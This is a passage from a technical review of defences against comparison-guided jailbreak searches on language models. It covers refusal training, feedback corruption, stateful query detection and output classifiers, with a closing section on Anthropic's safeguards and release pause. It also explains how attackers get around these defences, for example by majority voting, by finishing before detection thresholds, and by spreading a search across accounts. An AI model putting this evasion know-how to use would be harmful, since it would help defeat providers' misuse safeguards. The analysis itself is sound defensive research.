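| Comparison search and the attacks in *Fair ASR* | Some target models | Requests, judge, starting prompt, budget | No |
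| JailPO and GCG on Llama 2 | Requests, target, judges | GCG had far too little search | No |
| GCG at 0%, 2% and 54% on Llama 2 | Attack and model family | Requests and judge; amount of search for the 0% | No |
| GCG and varied settings on Llama 2 13B | Target, judge | One reply against the best of 392 | No |

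## Defences against comparison-guided search

A defender can stop a comparison-guided search even if some prompts could still jailbreak the target model. The search fails if the model refuses to compare the prompts, if its answers mislead the attacker, if the provider detects the search in time, or if a filter blocks the harmful reply. Zhang and colleagues suggest training models to refuse such comparisons and monitoring for runs of similar queries, but they tested neither defence.

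### Refusing to compare attacks

Models already withhold some feedback. Zhang and colleagues report that models often refuse to rate a jailbreak prompt, but that most of the models they tested would choose between two such prompts. Safety training evidently covers requests for ratings better than requests for comparisons.

A developer could close this gap with preference optimization. For prompts that ask for a comparison between two versions of a harmful request, the developer would label a refusal as the preferred output and a choice of either version as the rejected one. The training data would also need legitimate comparisons with the labels reversed, or the model might learn to refuse any comparison that mentions a dangerous subject.

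The evidence that this defence would work comes from only one model, GPT-4o mini, whose refusals left the search with no signal. Nobody seems to have published a test in which a developer added the refusal on purpose and measured its drawbacks.

A model would have to refuse nearly all comparisons to stop the search. If it refused nine in ten at random and the attacker repeated each refused request, the search would need ten times as many comparisons. The search averaged 12.5 queries on Claude Sonnet 3.5, so the average would rise to at most 125, still below the budget of 200. The many refusals would make the search easier to notice, though.

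The trigger for the refusal also matters. If the model refuses only when a suffix looks threatening, its refusals give the attacker information about the suffixes. A refusal triggered by the harmful request, which is the same in both candidates, doesn't show which suffix is better.

The main drawback of making a model reject every comparison involving harmful text is that it would be useless for several kinds of safety work. Red-teamers, who attack a model with its developer's permission, need to know which of two prompts is more dangerous, which is the same thing an attacker wants to know. Moderators have to decide which of two posts to deal with first. Safety evaluators use models to judge which of two replies is more harmful, and developers can use the same judgements to train other models to refuse.

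A model could refuse comparisons only when asked to predict which of two nearly identical prompts would get past its own refusal, which is the prediction that the search by Zhang and colleagues relies on. This would disrupt less legitimate use than a broader refusal, because moderators and evaluators mostly compare finished texts. Few people except red-teamers need the prediction, and a developer could give vetted red-teamers a version of the model that still makes it.

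The narrower rule would let an attacker keep using the target to compare replies. But an attacker can get the same comparisons from any capable open model, so the target's refusal wouldn't prevent them. Refusing to compare also doesn't protect a model from a prompt refined on another model.

Hiding log-probabilities doesn't remove the signal that guides the search, which succeeded on Claude Sonnet 3.5 without them. Providers still have a reason to hide them, since they guided the image attack on Qwen2.5-VL-72B much better than comparisons did. Zhang and colleagues also suggest limiting how models express confidence on security-sensitive queries. Limiting only numerical ratings would achieve little, because they were too coarse to guide the search. A broad limit would restrict expressions of uncertainty that can help people decide when to check a model's answer.

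### Giving the attacker bad feedback

A defender can also corrupt feedback instead of withholding it. Most of the research on this concerns image classifiers that return a probability for each label. A score-based attack uses these probabilities to decide which changes to an image to keep. A leading example is the Square attack, which Zhang and colleagues also used on images, replacing the scores with the model's comparisons. The defences are therefore aimed at nearly the same search, but one guided by scores rather than comparisons.

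*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) multiplies all of a classifier's logits by a random number at each query. If two labels have logits of 3 and 2, the top label's probability is 73% without scaling. A multiplier of 0.5 lowers it to 62%, and a multiplier of 2 raises it to 88%. An attacker who sees the probability fall from 73% to 62% may keep a change to the input that had no effect. The scaling doesn't change which label ranks first, so the classifier loses no accuracy. Dashtbani and colleagues report that the method improves robustness against the Square attack by up to 80%.

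Randomness has a well-known weakness, which is that an attacker can ask repeatedly and average the answers. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, therefore mislead the attacker in a fixed way. Let $f(x)$ be the margin, meaning the probability of the top label minus that of the runner-up. The attacker tries to lower it. The defence returns altered probabilities with a false margin $\tilde f(x)$, chosen to make

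$$\langle \nabla f(x),\ \nabla \tilde f(x) \rangle$$

as small as possible, which ideally means strongly negative. The false margin then tends to rise when the true one falls, and a random search rejects changes that would have helped and accepts ones that do harm. Two limits protect ordinary users: the top label must stay the same, and the probabilities may change only by a set total amount. In tests on two standard image collections, the defence reduced the success of four attacks without any loss of accuracy.

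A fixed deception can fail if the attacker works out the rule. Adversarial Attack on Attackers, a 2022 defence, reversed the direction of the score, and attackers beat it by trying to raise the score instead of lowering it. Its designers then mixed rising and falling stretches. Fu, Guo and Luo (*Dashed Line Defense*, 2026) beat that version by switching direction whenever progress stalled, which cut the classifier's accuracy under attack from 61.7% to 41.5%. Dashtbani and colleagues found almost the same countermeasure.

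Fu and colleagues' own defence breaks the relation between the true and displayed margins into short, disconnected pieces. For a true margin $m$ between 0 and $\tau$, the displayed value is one of

$$h\tau + (1-h)\,m \quad\text{or}\quad h\tau - h\,m,$$

where $h$ is a constant and the formula alternates between narrow strips of $m$. The same pattern repeats for larger margins. With $\tau = 8$, $h = 0.3$ and strips one-tenth as wide as the interval, a true margin of 5 appears as 0.9, and a margin of 4.4, which is better for the attacker, appears as about 5.5. The attacker rejects the improvement. Reversing direction isn't a reliable answer because the attacker can't tell which formula produced a given value.

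All three defences make confidence scores less accurate, which is a drawback for anyone who relies on the scores to decide when to double-check a prediction. They are also useless against comparisons, because they don't change the label, and the label in a comparison is the model's pick between two prompts. Both Fu and colleagues and Dashtbani and colleagues state that their methods don't protect against attacks that use only labels.

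Random scaling applies directly to language models, since multiplying the logits is the same as changing the temperature. This would make the model's answers to close comparisons vary more, but its preferred option would still be more likely, and a majority vote would recover it.

To corrupt a comparison, the defender has to give a wrong answer some of the time. A small share could be enough. Take the earlier example in which one change in five helps, and a comparer that accepts 60% of helpful changes and 5% of harmful ones. The search gains 0.08 steps per comparison. If the defender reverses a random share $\rho$ of the answers, the gain becomes

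$$g = 0.08 - 0.76\,\rho,$$

so reversing about one answer in ten ends all average progress. The effect is large because most changes are harmful and the comparer was correctly rejecting nearly all of them.

The attacker can undo much of this by repeating each comparison and taking the majority answer. With three votes per comparison, only about 3% of the decisions remain reversed, and the search gains about 0.019 steps per query, a quarter of its original speed. Reversing most of the answers doesn't help the defender, because the attacker can then do the opposite of each answer, so the most a defender can do is make the answers as uninformative as coin flips.

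A secret rule could decide which answers to reverse, so that the same question always gets the same wrong answer. This is the nearest text equivalent of the dashed line. Slightly different questions might still produce new errors to average over, though. A milder defence is for the model to call two prompts about equal unless the difference is large. The search moves in small steps, so it would get few useful answers, while a moderator comparing two very different posts would lose little. Nobody seems to have tested any of these ideas on text comparisons.

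Deliberately wrong answers are worse for honest users than refusals. A moderator who gets a refusal can ask someone else, but one who gets a false ranking won't know it is false. A provider could limit the false answers to suspected attackers, but if it can identify them, it can also refuse them.

### Spotting the search

A single comparison may look harmless, but a search consists of many nearly identical queries. A "stateful" defence stores earlier queries so that it can look for this pattern. Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed this approach for image classifiers in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020), and Zhang and colleagues suggest it for language models.

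A simple detector stores the queries from each account and measures how far each new query $x$ is from the $k$ most similar earlier ones, $x_1, \dots, x_k$. It flags the account if the average distance is below a threshold $\delta$:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} d(x, x_j) < \delta.$$

For text, $d$ could be the distance between the two queries' embeddings. Consecutive prompts in a suffix search share the whole request and much of the suffix, so the distances are small, whereas an ordinary person's questions are mostly about different things.

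The detector needs enough queries to see a pattern. Dashtbani and colleagues put attacks that see only an image classifier's label at thousands of queries, compared with dozens for the best score-based attacks. The comparison search on text often takes even fewer. The reported averages don't show how long each search took, but they do limit how many can have been long. If successful searches on GPT-4.1 mini averaged 4.9 queries, at most 43% of them can have reached a tenth query, because a larger share would have raised the average. The same reasoning gives these minimum shares for the hosted models:

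| Target model | Mean queries | Successes that ended before the 10th query | Successes that ended before the 50th query |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4.9 | At least 56% | At least 92% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.1 | At least 43% | At least 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 12.5 | No minimum | At least 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79.3 | No minimum | No minimum |

A detector that triggers after 50 similar queries would therefore have missed nearly every successful search on GPT-4.1 mini. On Claude Sonnet 4, it would have caught the 30 failed searches, if each used its full 200 queries. Those searches produced nothing harmful, but suspending the account after one of them would have stopped the attacker from trying the next request.

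A detector that flags accounts after fewer similar queries catches more searches but also flags more honest users. Someone improving a prompt sends many versions of it, a teacher may submit thirty essays with the same marking instructions, and software often sends a fixed text with one field changed. Suppose a service has a million accounts, 50 of which belong to attackers. If its detector catches all 50 but also flags one honest account in a thousand, it flags about 1,050 accounts. Fewer than 5% of those belong to attackers, so the provider would need to investigate before suspending anyone.

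The detector should be more precise if it also checks the content of the queries. A comparison query in this attack contains two almost identical versions of a harmful request, which is unusual enough to notice without any query history. Even short searches produce many queries if the attacker has many requests. The 50 searches on GPT-4.1 mini took about 440 queries, assuming that the one failure used the full budget. A detector that tracked how often an account sent harmful requests with strange endings could link these searches, even though the requests were different.

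A detector that keeps a separate history for each account will miss a search spread across several accounts. To find it, a provider would have to compare queries from different customers, which intrudes further on their privacy and produces more coincidental matches. No provider can monitor an attacker who runs an open model privately.

Monitoring can interrupt an automated attack, but it can also interrupt authorized testing, as it did when OpenAI suspended the team testing Indirect Harmfulness Optimization.

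### Filtering prompts and replies

A provider can also use classifiers separate from the model. An input classifier checks the prompt before the model answers, and an output classifier checks the reply. If either finds something harmful, the user doesn't get the answer.

A suffix search leaves the harmful request in plain words, so an input classifier could stop every comparison and every test. The random tokens in the suffix are another warning sign. The perplexity filter that stopped GCG on Llama-2 might also work here, but it could block honest users who paste in code, error messages or unusual strings.

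Output classifiers are useful because the target's comparisons guide the search towards prompts that overcome the target's own refusal, but give no direct information about a separate classifier. If a classifier caught 95% of harmful replies, an average of one of the 20 jailbreaks that Zhang and colleagues obtained from Claude Sonnet 4 would get through. A real attacker might do better by looking for kinds of replies that the classifier tends to miss.

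In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute showed that yes-or-no feedback can be enough to defeat deployed classifiers. However, the attack took 660,000 to 800,000 queries, and the classifiers flagged very many of them.

Anthropic uses classifiers to limit what different users can do with its strongest models. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 9 November 2026), the two are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organizations with a legitimate need in those fields can apply for Mythos. This makes the safeguards less of a burden on professionals, but people who haven't applied, or don't qualify, still run into the filters.

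Published evidence on how well these safeguards resist jailbreaks is mostly general. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. This finding is not a success rate, and it does not rule out less serious jailbreaks. The red-team study may have found jailbreaks of that kind when persuasive rewriting sometimes worked on Fable 5.1.

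According to the system card, Fable 5.1 is better at cyberattacks than earlier models, so Anthropic chose a wider safety margin and accepted that its classifiers would block some harmless or borderline requests. They produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but still trigger more often than those on Opus 5, another Claude model. Anthropic also loosened one rule so that all users can look for vulnerabilities in source code.

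Much of the comparison attack's test set also falls outside safeguards built for biology and cybersecurity. Zhang and colleagues included requests involving fraud and misinformation, where the main defence may be the model's own refusal. Mythos 5.1 had mixed results compared with Mythos 5 on Anthropic's standard tests of harmful requests and user wellbeing.

A classifier can do very well on an attack its developers already know. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that when Fable 5 returned on 1 July 2026, its new classifier blocked over 99% of attempts at the jailbreak that had prompted US export controls. That result doesn't show how the classifier would handle an unfamiliar attack, and an attacker who can keep trying could still get past a classifier that blocks 99% of attempts.

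In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. The company had found them "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The quoted passage gives no start date for the pause and no measurable standard for ending it.

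The pause on releases is separate from Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model from November to January, although some news reports treat them as the same thing. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the training delay doesn't affect the models already on sale. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety work, in addition to dozens it had already moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. As of 5 December 2026, Anthropic doesn't appear to have announced an end to the release pause.
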